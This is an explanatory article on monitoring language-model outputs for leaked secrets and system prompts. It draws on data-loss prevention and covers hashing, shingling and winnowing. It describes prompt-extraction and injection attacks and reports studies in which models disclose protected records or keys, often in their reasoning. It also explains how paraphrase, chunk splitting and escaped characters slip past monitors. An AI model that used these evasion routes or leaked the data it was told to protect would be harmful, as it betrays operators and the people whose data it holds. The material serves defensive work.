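# Monitoring the output of language-model systems for leaked secrets and instructions

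## What output monitoring does and what it takes from data-loss prevention

An output monitor is software that inspects what a language-model system is about to send and can pass, change, block or report it. Operators use monitors to catch text that should stay inside the system, such as hidden instructions, passwords, or other people's personal data. Output monitoring takes most of its vocabulary and many of its methods from data-loss prevention (DLP). Companies were already buying DLP products in the 2000s to inspect email, uploads and file copies for confidential material.

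For example, the operator of a retailer's support chatbot might write a system prompt, a page of instructions that precedes every conversation and that customers do not see. The prompt sets the bot's tone, explains the returns policy and caps the discount the bot may offer an unhappy customer. It also contains an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), because pasting it there was the quickest way to make order lookups work. A customer gets the bot to repeat its instructions, and the model writes a reply containing the whole page, including the discount cap and the key. Before the reply reaches the customer, the monitor compares it with a list of strings the operator wants to keep secret. It finds the key, withholds the reply, sends a stock apology instead and alerts the operator. A leak occurs when protected information reaches someone not entitled to it, so strictly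 speaking this was not a leak.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that over 80% of the deployed applications tested leaked content from their system prompts. Keys and other access secrets were rare among the leaked material, at 1.6%, but one popular travel-planning application had a working key for the Amap mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key. A prompt without any key can still be worth stealing. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose hidden instructions cover internal API routes and the rules for actions on accounts, which would give an attacker a fair idea of where to attack next.

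The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises operators to keep API keys, database credentials and connection strings out of system prompts and not to treat the prompt as a secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) quotes this guidance. Monitoring output is no substitute for following it, but operators cannot remove everything sensitive from the prompt, because the model needs some of it to do its job.

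### What the model reads, and why it cannot keep part of it private

A language model takes in one long text, called the context, and continues it. The application assembles the context for each call. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of the context: system instructions, the conversation so far, the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results.

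For *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built a small document-chat application as a target for testing defences. A template puts the system instructions first, then descriptions of the available tools (one lists the stored documents, another reads a document), then the user's question. The application fills in the template and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a formatted request to run a tool. If it returns a request, the application runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole text again. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which the application forwards to the user.

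By the time the model writes its final answer, it can copy from anything in its context, including any file it opened along the way. Some of the attacks that Gakh and Bahsi ran extracted the tool descriptions along with the instructions. The model also writes tool requests, and a request to a tool that sends email or fetches web pages can itself carry data out of the system.

Telling a model to keep information confidential is not a reliable safeguard, because prompts have no strict syntax that separates commands from data. Older software can have one, so that a database treats a customer's surname as a surname whatever characters it contains. Gakh and Bahsi call the boundary between "code" and "data" in prompts blurry, since both are ordinary human language and models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. The operator's confidentiality instruction is one more sentence in the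 context, and the model may follow other text there instead.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in a web page or document that the model later reads (indirect injection). Indirect injection is important for monitoring because the user may be innocent and the data may be going to a third party. Attackers can use injection to extract the system prompt, among other things. Nayan and colleagues distinguish injection, system-prompt extraction and jailbreaking (getting round a model's behavioural restrictions), and point out that success at one does not establish success at another.

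The measurements so far give little reason to trust the model with a secret. Among the applications that leaked in the real-world study, about 52% had defensive instructions in the prompt, some of which explicitly called the prompt confidential. Such instructions are therefore not enough to prevent leaks, though the figure doesn't measure how much they help, because it covers only applications that leaked. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* tested whether an adaptive attacker, one who changes approach after seeing how the defence responds, could extract a secret from the system prompts of models from a broad commercial catalogue. Eight in ten models leaked the secret.

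Nayan and colleagues assume that the model may leak, so they put the defence outside it. Their system, AdvGuard, blocks incoming queries that look like part of an extraction attempt. It does not examine the model's replies, so it cannot determine whether anything leaked. An output monitor examines each reply before it is sent and can often compare it with the protected text, though it may have no information about how the user elicited the reply.

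### Data-loss prevention before language models

DLP has had many names. Hauer, in *Data Leakage Prevention* (2014), lists extrusion prevention, content monitoring and filtering, and outbound content compliance among others, and complains that the field lacks consistent terminology. An early definition that held up well came from the analyst Rich Mogull, who in 2007 described products that apply central policies to identify, monitor and protect data "through deep content analysis". When testing two products, the security firm ERNW (2009) took three capabilities from this definition: identify, monitor and react.

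Data-loss prevention classifies data by its state. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) describes three states. Data at rest is stored in databases, backups and file systems. Data in use is open in front of someone, in a document or an email, and is therefore readable as plain text. Data in motion is travelling between machines, within a network or out of it. In the retailer's chatbot, the stored system prompt and order records are at rest, the assembled context is in use, and the reply, which an output monitor checks, is in motion.

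Cheng, Liu and Yao (2017), in *Enterprise data breach*, survey the ways of recognising confidential material, and nearly all of them turn up again in monitors for language models:

- Regular expressions are written patterns that match anything with the right shape, such as a credit card number; they are simple to use and raise many false alarms.
- Fingerprinting computes short codes (hashes) from protected documents and looks for the same codes in outgoing data, which works until somebody alters the text.
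- Collection intersection measures how many short runs of characters an outgoing text shares with a protected one, and so tolerates light editing, at a higher cost in computing and storage.
- Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples what sensitive text looks like and cope better with changed wording, but they need a lot of training data.
- Watermarking puts a mark into the data, so that its appearance in an outbound document signals a possible leak.
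- Behaviour analysis ignores the content and looks for unusual access or activity, again with many false alarms.
- Honeytokens are bait records with no legitimate use, planted so that an insider who touches them gives the game away.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that existing data-loss prevention (DLP) techniques are effective against accidental and plain-text leaks but "fundamentally unable to identify encrypted or obfuscated information leaks". They draw partly on a systematic test of three major vendors' products on web traffic. The products could stop an employee's accidental upload, but an insider or malware could easily get past them by disguising the data. Hauer reached a similar conclusion three years earlier, citing a 2012 survey by Shabtai, Elovici and Rokach which found that companies used DLP products mainly to prevent accidents. Hauer grants that the products had since added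 some protection against malicious insiders, but argues that buying one off the shelf does not solve the problem and that vendors should design for the cleverest user instead of the "dumbest assumable user".

DLP can still be useful, because many leaks are accidental. Cheng and colleagues cite an Intel Security study that attributed 43% of corporate data leakage to employees and classed half of that as accidental. Accidental leaks can also be large. In 2016, a staff member at the Australian Red Cross Blood Service put documents on more than 550,000 blood donors, including their medical and sexual histories, in a public directory of its website.

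### What carries over to language models

Output monitoring can be introduced in almost the same steps as data-loss prevention. In *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Data Pillar* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) tells organisations to inventory their data, choose the points where a tool can inspect it, and run the tool in monitor-only mode first. They then study the results and adjust the policy before letting the tool block anything. NSA's *Data Pillar* guidelines repeat this sequence, which is meant to limit disruption to the business. If an operator turns on blocking for a chatbot without first reviewing its ordinary replies, customers will probably be the ones who discover the false alarms.

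NSA also warns that placing DLP tools only at the system's outer boundary is inadequate, and recommends placing them at points throughout the architecture. This matters for applications in which the model can call tools, because a monitor that checks only chat replies doesn't inspect the emails the model writes.

One part of the job even gets easier. Cheng and colleagues consider scale the most severe problem of content-based DLP, since a large company may have terabytes of material to compare with its traffic. A system prompt is usually short and the operator has the exact text, so checking every reply against it costs very little. (Retrieved documents and customer records are another matter, and there the old problem of scale comes back.)

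DLP assumes that changing a secret's form takes work, and this assumption does not carry over to language models. *A survey on data leakage prevention systems* notes that confidential data can appear in different forms in different channels, but with an ordinary file transfer, somebody has to make the change. Matching therefore does well on accidents, because a careless employee attaches the spreadsheet as it is, and badly on theft, because a thief encrypts or rewrites it first. A language model can translate, summarise or paraphrase a passage for anyone who asks, and people use it for those abilities. So a user with no technical skill can produce the kind of leak that defeated the products in the surveys.

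Nayan and colleagues define system-prompt leakage as verbatim, near-verbatim or semantically equivalent reconstruction of the prompt, even if the attacker collects the pieces over several replies. A monitor that checks each reply separately may not flag any single reply.

Following an international standard, Hauer treats data as a formal representation of information, and DLP as a technique for protecting data. The chatbot's key fits that description well. It is useful only to someone who can recover every character, so the monitor has a definite string to look for, even if the model can also disguise it. By contrast, if the discount cap is 15% and the bot tells a haggling customer that it cannot go any higher than that, it has leaked the rule, though its reply may not share a single phrase with the system prompt.

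Nobody in that exchange was attacking the system. In DLP, accidental leaks were the easy case because they were plain copies. A language model writes each reply anew, so it can accidentally leak a secret in paraphrase. The surveys' more reassuring finding, that DLP tools catch accidental leaks, therefore holds for language models only when the model copies the text.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

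Three numbers measure how well a monitor works. The table shows invented counts for a chatbot that produced 10,000 replies, 20 of which contained protected information.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply with protected information | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless reply | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real leaks that the monitor catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real leaks, here 18 of 118, or about 15%. Precision is low because harmless outputs outnumber leaks by about 500 to 1, so flagging just 1% of them produces 100 false alarms, compared with 18 real leaks caught. Whoever reads the alerts will therefore spend most of their time on false alarms.

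Precision therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor, and precision measured on a test set may not hold on a live system. Gakh and Bahsi evaluated detectors on 11,000 malicious prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. That mix is sensible for measuring recall on many kinds of attack, but a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 92% on it. The false-positive rate carries over better between settings, provided the harmless examples resemble real use, but it has to be considered alongside the expected volume of traffic. Nayan and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 3.4% for AdvGuard, with recall between 91% and 100%. With the traffic mix in the table, a rate of 3.4% would mean about 340 false alarms, and only one alert in eighteen would be real even with perfect recall.

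## Deciding what to protect and which outputs to read

The number of false alarms a monitor raises depends largely on what the operator sets it to find. A 40-character key almost never appears in a harmless reply by chance, but a shop's replies routinely include names and addresses. Before choosing a detection method, the operator therefore needs to list the information that must stay inside the system and every place the system sends text.

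### Four kinds of protected data

Exact values, such as API keys, access tokens, passwords and database connection strings, are the easiest secrets to monitor for, because the monitor can search every output for any value the operator has. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) scored simulated leaks and gave each secret value six times the weight of a leaked phrase from the prompt. One reason was that a model cannot produce a unique string by accident, while a phrase like "be helpful" could appear in any response. The operator may not know about a key in a document that the model will retrieve later, so the monitor also needs a detector for the general format of keys.

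Confidential wording includes the system prompt and everything else an application adds to the context without showing the user. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, lists developer instructions, retrieved policy text and descriptions of the tools the model can call. Stolen tool descriptions give an attacker the names and parameters of tools to target. A monitor can catch direct quotes from this text by looking for long runs of shared words. To catch a reworded rule, it has to compare meanings, which is slower and less certain.

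The label on the hidden text seems to make little difference to whether the model repeats it. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, the blogger Eric (2026) put the same invented policy in four places: the system prompt, a block marked as developer instructions, a retrieved note and a tool description. The policy contained one distinctive token and three facts, among them a threshold and a routing code. In 20 attempts at extraction, the model (a version of Gemma 4) reproduced at least two of the three facts 19 times, but an exact search for the token caught only 10 of these leaks. The search missed the other nine because the model had put formatting backslashes in front of the token's underscores, a change that was barely visible on screen. This was a tiny test of one model, but it gives a good reason to strip formatting before matching.

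Personal, medical and payment data are harder to protect because the operator usually wants to cover a whole category rather than a list of strings. Regular expressions work for card numbers and social security numbers, but names and diagnoses have no fixed format, so the monitor needs a trained classifier to find them. Whether an output is a leak also depends on the user, since a patient may read her own diagnosis but not anyone else's. The application has to pass the user's identity to the monitor, or the monitor will either block people from their own records or show them other people's.

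*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested this situation on Apertus, an open Swiss model, and on five other model families. Each simulated service, such as a hospital portal or a tax office, had three synthetic records in its system prompt. One belonged to the logged-in user, and a rule prohibited the model from disclosing the other two. Most models refused a direct request for another person's data. But when the user invited the model to correct a wrong value, both sizes of Apertus disclosed the record in about 95% of requests.

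A filter for identifiers could catch those replies, since they contain the number or the diagnosis, but it would miss other leaks in the same experiments. Apertus answered yes-or-no questions about another person's diagnosis correctly 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Refusals also revealed information. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused a question about mental health for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. No detector can find a diagnosis in the word "yes", so for data like this the operator's best protection is to load only the records that the user may see.

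Memorised training text differs from the other material to protect because it was never in the context. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and these can include copyrighted text or somebody's contact details. A company that trained its own model can fingerprint the sensitive parts of the training data and compare outputs with them. A company that rents a model usually has no copy of that data, so it cannot compile a complete list of sensitive passages. It can still fingerprint particular works it worries about and run its ordinary personal-data detectors, which work the same way wherever the data came from.

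### Whether a system prompt is a secret

In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched a new version of Bing Chat, the Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to print its hidden instructions. The blogger chichi0513 (2026) recounts in *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure* that the instructions included the product's internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. Snapchat's My AI leaked its entire prompt the same year, according to Deep and colleagues. Both chatbots revealed rules of behaviour. Deep and colleagues also list a 2026 incident that is hardly comparable and had far more obvious consequences, in which the agent platform Moltbook leaked credentials, namely 1.5 million API tokens, including OpenAI keys in plain text.

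OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret follows from the same distinction. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* also warns developers not to use the prompt as a security control. Anyone who uses an application for long enough can work out many of its rules from its behavior without seeing the prompt. On this view, a leaked prompt does real damage only if it contains something that should have been kept elsewhere, or if the operator relied on it to do a job that belongs to ordinary software. One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the limit gains very little if the bank's software enforces it, but if only the prompt enforces it, the bank has a serious problem whether or not the prompt leaks.

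That page belongs to the 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the category under its new name, "hidden context exposure". SecureFlag and Eric both say the category has widened from the system prompt to all the hidden text in the context. The advice, which is much the same as before, is that developers should assume people can discover any of this text.

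Some developers go further and publish their prompts. Anthropic began posting the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024. These developers don't need a monitor to block quotations from the prompt, but they may still want one for the rest of the context. 0DIN's *Security boundary*, part of a scheme for classifying flaws in AI models, rates prompt extraction as low-severity but notes that some organisations want to keep their prompts private for competitive reasons.

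*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) gives a commercial reason to protect prompts. Many companies build products on the same few models, so the prompt may give a company more of an advantage over its rivals than the model does. The paper cites PromptBase, a marketplace where people sell prompts. It also cites methods that reconstruct a prompt from the replies to ordinary questions, which limits what any monitor can do for the prompt's owner. The paper points out that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is to withhold it from the model, which then cannot follow it.

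OWASP is mainly worried about break-ins, while Jiang and colleagues also worry about copying, and an operator can accept both arguments. The retailer's discount cap from the previous section is harder to reconcile with OWASP's argument. Even if the checkout software refuses any discount above 15%, as OWASP would want, a customer who has read the cap will still hold out for 15%. Bargaining limits and fraud-detection rules lose much of their value once people know them, however well the software enforces them. It is sensible to write every prompt as if it will leak, and to keep out anything that would do serious harm if it did. A check for long verbatim passages is still worth running, since it takes little effort and at least slows copying.

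### Taking a credential out of the context

An attacker needs a key to leak only once, so even a monitor with 90% recall protects it poorly. Keeping the key out of the context protects it better, because the model then cannot copy it into a reply, whatever the user types.

Deep and colleagues placed three secrets in the system prompt of a test application and ran an automated adaptive attacker against it, with ten attempts in each round. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with default safety settings and no other defence. All three models leaked all three secrets. Gemini and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude took longer, with its worst leak at round 300.

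Removing a secret from the prompt is usually simple in principle. The model in the retailer's chatbot has to request an order by its number, but the key to the order system never has to be in its prompt. The application can store the key separately and attach it when it carries out the model's request. Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off between keeping a prompt private and having the model follow it, but that doesn't arise here because the model doesn't need the key to make the request.

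Moving the key does not remove the access it gives. Someone who can steer the model can still make it look up other people's orders, so the application must check that each order belongs to the logged-in customer. OWASP tells developers not to delegate such checks to the model, and Otroshi Shahreza tested models that were given this task. In one set of tests, the system prompt allowed a person's registered representative to receive that person's data. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B correctly served 96% of the registered representatives, but it also gave the data to 28% of users whom the record did not name. When a user claimed to be the representative but was logged in under a different name, the model disclosed the record in 91% of cases, and its reasoning included justifications for the mismatch.

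Removal is sometimes impractical. A support bot that confirms a delivery address has to read the address, and a medical assistant has to read the patient's diagnosis. In these cases the operator can at least restrict the context to one person's records. But a coding agent may open a configuration file that contains a forgotten password, or a user may paste a password into the chat. The operator does not control these inputs, and the output monitor may be the first safeguard applied to the secret.

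### Which outputs to read

The retailer's monitor checked the reply on the customer's screen. Most applications send text to several other places, and each one can have different readers:

- Final replies include refusals and error messages as well as answers. A model can quote a protected value while explaining why it will not disclose it.
- Displayed reasoning is the working that some models write before their answer. Applications may show it in full, show a summary or hide it.
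- Tool-call arguments are the details in the model's tool requests, such as the body of an email or the words of a web search. Even a search sends its words to another company. (A later section covers limits on where these calls can go.)
- Generated files can contain data in places that a reader does not normally look, such as hidden spreadsheet columns or document properties. The monitor has to extract the text before it can check it.
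- Links and image addresses can carry data after the name of the website. Some chat windows fetch images automatically, in which case the data leaves without a click.
- Logs often contain the whole context along with the reply, and the engineers or outside contractors who read them may have no right to the customer's data. The monitor's own alerts belong here too, so they should give the name of the secret and leave out its value.

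For a small chatbot without tools, the only outputs to monitor may be replies and logs. An operator who adds an email tool or turns on displayed reasoning has added an output, and should update the monitor to cover it the same day.

### Private data in reasoning text

Developers have often treated reasoning as working notes, and models are less careful there than in their answers. Otroshi Shahreza counts reasoning as output because interfaces may display it, logs may keep it, and some model services feed it back into the conversation later. In the tests of the four model families with a reasoning mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

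Checking only the answers would have given the wrong impression of some of those models. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed protected data when the reasoning was counted too. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers but exposed records in half of its replies. Gemma 4 did much better, at 16% for the smaller version and 3% for the larger. Apertus 8B got worse on both measures, with leaking answers rising from 69% to 79% and total exposure reaching 87%.

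These rates come from requests designed to extract protected records, so an operator should not expect them in everyday traffic. But even without an attack, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

Earlier work had found the same pattern. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (August 2025) gave models a password and told them never to reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed it in its answers, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned. Operators who display only a summary therefore can't assume that summarising has removed the details. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) extends the finding to agents that infer sensitive facts by combining pieces of private information. With reasoning on, the leak rate in the final responses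 of four models fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

Instructing a model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any model Otroshi Shahreza tested. A partial explanation comes from *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), which labelled 200 leaks by hand and found that models with access to private data tend to use it freely and repeatedly while working towards an answer. The study also concludes that leaks in answers are not just a consequence of leaks in reasoning, so a monitor that reads only one of the two will miss leaks in the other.

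The simplest remedy is to hide the reasoning from users, but private information in it can still leak through the logs or later turns of the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza tested for leaks in later turns by removing the other person's record after the first turn, so that it remained only in the earlier reasoning, and then asking about it again. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. An operator can prevent this by deleting old reasoning from the history, where the model service allows it.

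Where users see the reasoning, the monitor should check it as strictly as the answer, and in more languages. Most of the models in these tests reasoned in English even when the records were in German, French or Italian, and sometimes translated the records while reasoning. Account numbers stay the same in translation, but a search for a diagnosis in the original German would miss its English translation.

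### Holding a reply or checking it as it streams

Chat applications commonly show a reply a few words at a time as the model writes it. This makes monitoring harder, because a monitor is most accurate when it has the full text.

The safest arrangement is to check the whole reply before releasing any of it. Deep and colleagues tested a filter that checked responses before delivery, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, their scoring program looked for verbatim strings, much like the filter, so both could have missed an encoded secret. Checking the whole reply first also delays the reader. A model that writes 50 tokens (short pieces of words) per second needs eight seconds to write a 400-token reply, so someone who could have started reading almost at once has to wait eight seconds plus the time the check takes.

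An application can avoid the delay by sending each chunk immediately and checking it at the same time. If the monitor finds a secret, it can cut off the rest of the reply and alert the operator, but it cannot take back what the user has already received. Such a monitor cannot be relied on to keep a password secret, but it is still useful because the operator learns that the password needs changing.

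Checking each chunk separately before releasing it can miss a secret that is split between chunks. If a 40-character key arrives as two chunks of 20 characters, neither chunk contains the whole key, and both pass. To prevent this, the monitor can hold back the last L − 1 characters received, where L is the length of the longest protected string. It adds each new chunk to the held text, searches the combined text, and releases all but the new last L − 1 characters. The monitor then has the whole secret before it releases any of it. For a 40-character key, it holds back 39 characters, or roughly ten tokens of ordinary English, which delays the output by a fifth of a second at 50 tokens per second. If the monitor strips out formatting before it searches, it has to count the 39 characters after stripping, or a few added backslashes will push the start of the key out of the held text.

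How well a monitor can check a reply as it streams depends on the kind of data. Keys and card numbers have a known maximum length, so a short window is enough. A monitor that flags any run of seven words from the system prompt needs to hold back only six. A paraphrase has no fixed length, and the sentence that reveals an instruction may make sense only with the one before it. *PromptKeeper*'s detector, for example, computes an average over all the tokens in a reply, so it cannot produce a result until the model has finished. An operator who needs to stop reworded leaks has to hold the whole reply, or at least hold each paragraph until it is complete and accept that the monitor will miss some leaks that span two paragraphs. To catch a secret that leaks in pieces over several replies, the monitor has to keep the earlier replies and search them together with the new one.

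A single application can use both modes. The retailer could stream its chat replies through a short window that it checks for keys, and hold each email until it has checked the whole text. Holding a tool call or a file adds only the time the check takes, because nobody watches the model write it and the application can't act on it until it is complete.

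## Matching secrets the operator already knows

An operator who has a copy of a secret can give it to the monitor to search for. This works almost perfectly for a long random key that the model copies exactly, and less well for text that is short, ordinary or easy to reword.

### Searching for an exact value

The monitor needs a list of protected values, and the operator can store each one as it is or as a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it and check whether the guess gives the same code. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret key, so someone who steals the list can't check guesses without stealing the key as well.

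Before searching, the monitor normalises the reply by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, line breaks and formatting marks. This step would remove the backslashes that hid nine leaks in Eric's small test. If the list contains the values themselves, the monitor then runs an ordinary text search. If the list contains hashes, the monitor hashes every run of characters of the right length and looks up each result. A 2,000-character reply contains 1,981 runs of 20 characters, which a computer can hash in a few milliseconds. The operator has to normalise the stored values in the same way before hashing them, because changing one character gives a completely different hash.

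Accidental matches are not a concern for a random key. A key of 20 characters drawn from the 62 letters and digits has 62²⁰, or about 7 × 10³⁵, possible values. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day, each with 2,000 places where a key could start, it would produce about 7 × 10¹³ candidate strings in a century. Even if they were all random characters, the chance that any of them matched the key would be about 1 in 10²². Ignoring the difference between capitals and small letters leaves about 10³¹ possible values, still far more than enough to make an accidental match negligibly unlikely. The monitor can therefore block a reply on a single match without waiting for human review.

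Secrets that are short or were chosen to be easy to remember can match harmless text by chance. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possible values, and a shop's replies are full of prices, years and order numbers. If the code is 2026, the monitor will flag every reply that mentions that year. Names cause the same problem. A case-insensitive search for a customer called Ward flags any reply about a hospital ward. Heavy normalisation makes this worse, because removing all spaces and punctuation joins neighbouring numbers into new ones. For values like these, the monitor needs further evidence, such as another detail from the same customer's record.

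### Scoring longer text by shared word sequences

Searching a reply for the whole system prompt fails if the model leaves out a sentence or changes a word. Monitors for longer text therefore split the text into short overlapping sequences and count how many appear in the reply.

The method comes from work on duplicate web pages in the 1990s. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, starts by reducing each document to a plain sequence of tokens, without formatting, punctuation or capitals. He then takes every run of *w* consecutive tokens, which he calls a shingle. If the tokens are words, a shingle is the same thing as an n-gram. Writing S(A) for the set of shingles in document A, he defines two scores:

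- Resemblance = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|, the shared shingles as a fraction of all the shingles in either document.
- Containment of A in B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|, the shared shingles as a fraction of those in A.

An output monitor needs to measure containment, the share of the protected text that appears in the reply. If a 2,000-word reply quotes a 200-word prompt in full, containment is 100%, but resemblance, which measures the overlap against all the text in either document, is only about 10%.

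Suppose the retailer's prompt includes this 12-word instruction: "Never offer an unhappy customer a discount above fifteen percent without approval." It has eight five-word sequences. The chatbot repeats the instruction but changes the sixth word from "a" to "any".

| Five-word sequence in the instruction | Still in the reply? |
| --- | --- |
| never offer an unhappy customer | Yes |
| offer an unhappy customer a | No |
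| an unhappy customer a discount | No |
| unhappy customer a discount above | No |
| customer a discount above fifteen | No |
| a discount above fifteen percent | No |
| discount above fifteen percent without | Yes |
| above fifteen percent without approval | Yes |

Changing one word means that five of the eight sequences no longer match, so the score is 3/8, or 37.5%. Broder points out that changing one token affects *w* shingles. If the chatbot also writes "15%" for "fifteen percent", as chatbots tend to, only the first sequence still matches and the score falls to 12.5%, even though the reply tells a customer the same thing.

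### Choosing n and the threshold

A smaller n makes the score less sensitive to edits. With three-word sequences, seven of the instruction's ten would still match after the change from "a" to "any", for a score of 70%. With seven-word sequences, none would match, because all six include the changed word. But short sequences are also more likely to appear in harmless replies. At n = 1, an answer about an ordinary sale could share "customer", "discount", "offer" and "percent" with the instruction.

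The best guidance on n comes from plagiarism detection. In *Winnowing* (2003), Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken describe several years of running MOSS, a service that compares students' programming assignments using runs of characters, where Broder's example uses words. For every type of document, they found a length at which matches were probably copying and a slightly shorter length at which obvious false alarms appeared in large numbers. They had run no formal experiments on this, and the right length varied by document type, so operators have to find their own by trying several values on ordinary replies.

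The operator also has to decide how much overlap counts as a leak. The strictest rule is to block any reply that shares a single n-gram with the protected text. With n = 5, this rule would catch both edited versions of the retailer's instruction, but a rule requiring 50% overlap would miss them. Microsoft's data-protection suite, Purview, lets administrators set the required match for document fingerprinting anywhere from 30% to 90%. According to its documentation, a high setting gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most documents. The feature is meant for standard forms and needs a template of at least 256 characters, while the retailer's instruction has about 80.

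The score also depends on the length of the text it is measured against. A 1,000-word prompt has 996 five-word sequences, so a reply that quotes the 12-word instruction exactly contains only 0.8% of them, well below any sensible threshold. The operator can avoid this by scoring each instruction or paragraph separately, and can then set a lower threshold for the instructions that would do the most harm if they leaked.

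Any rule of this kind needs a list of exceptions for stock phrases, which also appear in harmless replies. At n = 5, a two-word phrase such as "be helpful" is too short to match, but a longer one such as "let me know if you have any questions" still needs an exception. Some of the prompt is also meant to be repeated. The retailer put its returns policy in the prompt so that the chatbot would explain it to customers, and a monitor that blocks this explanation breaks the product.

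Schleimer and colleagues handle this problem by fingerprinting the boilerplate too and labeling it so that the system discards any match with it. In MOSS, the boilerplate is usually code that the teacher handed out. Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, used frequency instead. When they grouped 30 million web documents by similarity, they ignored every shingle that more than 1,000 documents shared. Nearly all of these shingles were machine-generated text, and they either didn't affect the similarity scores or made unrelated pages look alike.

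The operator of a chatbot can use both methods, by listing the public parts of the prompt and by removing any sequence that often appears in a sample of ordinary replies. Someone should review the removed sequences, because if the chatbot has been leaking its discount cap all along, the leaked wording will be common in the sample and the monitor will ignore it.

### Storing fewer hashes for large collections

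For a single system prompt, the monitor can store a hash of every n-gram. At 8 bytes per hash, the 996 five-word sequences in a 1,000-word prompt take up about 8 kilobytes. Protecting a company's whole document archive is harder, because the archive contains almost as many sequences as words or characters.

Hashing already saves some space. Broder notes that a seven-word shingle takes 40 to 50 bytes, and in his experiment he replaced each shingle with a 5-byte code. A rolling hash saves time as well. It treats a run of *k* characters as a *k*-digit number in some base *b*, so that moving one character along the text only means removing the first digit and adding a new one at the end:

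H(c₂…cₖ₊₁) = (H(c₁…cₖ) − c₁bᵏ⁻¹) × b + cₖ₊₁

In tests with runs of about 50 characters, Schleimer and colleagues found that computing each 64-bit hash from scratch made fingerprinting more than four times slower.

To save more space, the system has to discard some hashes, and it must choose the same ones in the original and the copy. Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work, because one extra character at the start of a file shifts all the positions. Another method keeps only the hashes divisible by some number *p*. This choice depends on the text rather than its position, but it can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this on 500,000 web pages with *p* = 50, one stretch of almost 30,000 characters had no fingerprint, so a copy of any part of it would have gone unnoticed.

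Winnowing slides a window over a list of hashes and, at each position, keeps the smallest hash in the window. If there is a tie, it keeps the rightmost one. One example uses a window of four hashes and a list of 17 that begins 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17.

The first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so winnowing keeps the 17. The next two windows contain the same 17 and add nothing. The fourth window has a 17 at each end, so winnowing keeps the one on the right. After the last window, there are five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

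Because every window contributes a hash, the gaps between selected hashes cannot exceed a fixed size. If the window covers *w* hashes of *k*-character runs, two texts that share a passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters always share a fingerprint. In the web experiment, *w* was 100 and *k* was 50, so the system was guaranteed to detect any copied passage of 149 characters or more. It kept about 2% of the hashes, close to the theoretical 2/(*w* + 1). Keeping the same share by divisibility would have left roughly a 13.5% chance of missing a given 149-character passage.

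A 149-character passage is one or two sentences long. That minimum may be fine for an archive of contracts, but it would let the retailer's 80-character instruction through. Some other ways of saving space also miss short passages, which makes them unsuitable for chat replies. Keeping a fixed number of hashes per document, for example, works for finding near-copies of whole documents, but a single paragraph would probably share none of the hashes kept for the book it came from.

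Sampling also weakens the defence against deliberate copying. Broder and colleagues describe the security of their system as rather limited because its sampling rule never changes. In their view, a rival design that draws new samples from a larger stored set is more secure but needs much more storage. For a system prompt, it is simpler to keep everything than to sample.

### Matching database records

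For customer records, DLP products use exact data matching (EDM), which compares outgoing text with the actual values in a database. EDM flags only US social security numbers that belong to the organisation's own customers or patients, whereas an ordinary pattern flags anything in the same format. Microsoft's version accepts a table of up to 100 million rows, which the organisation can refresh daily.

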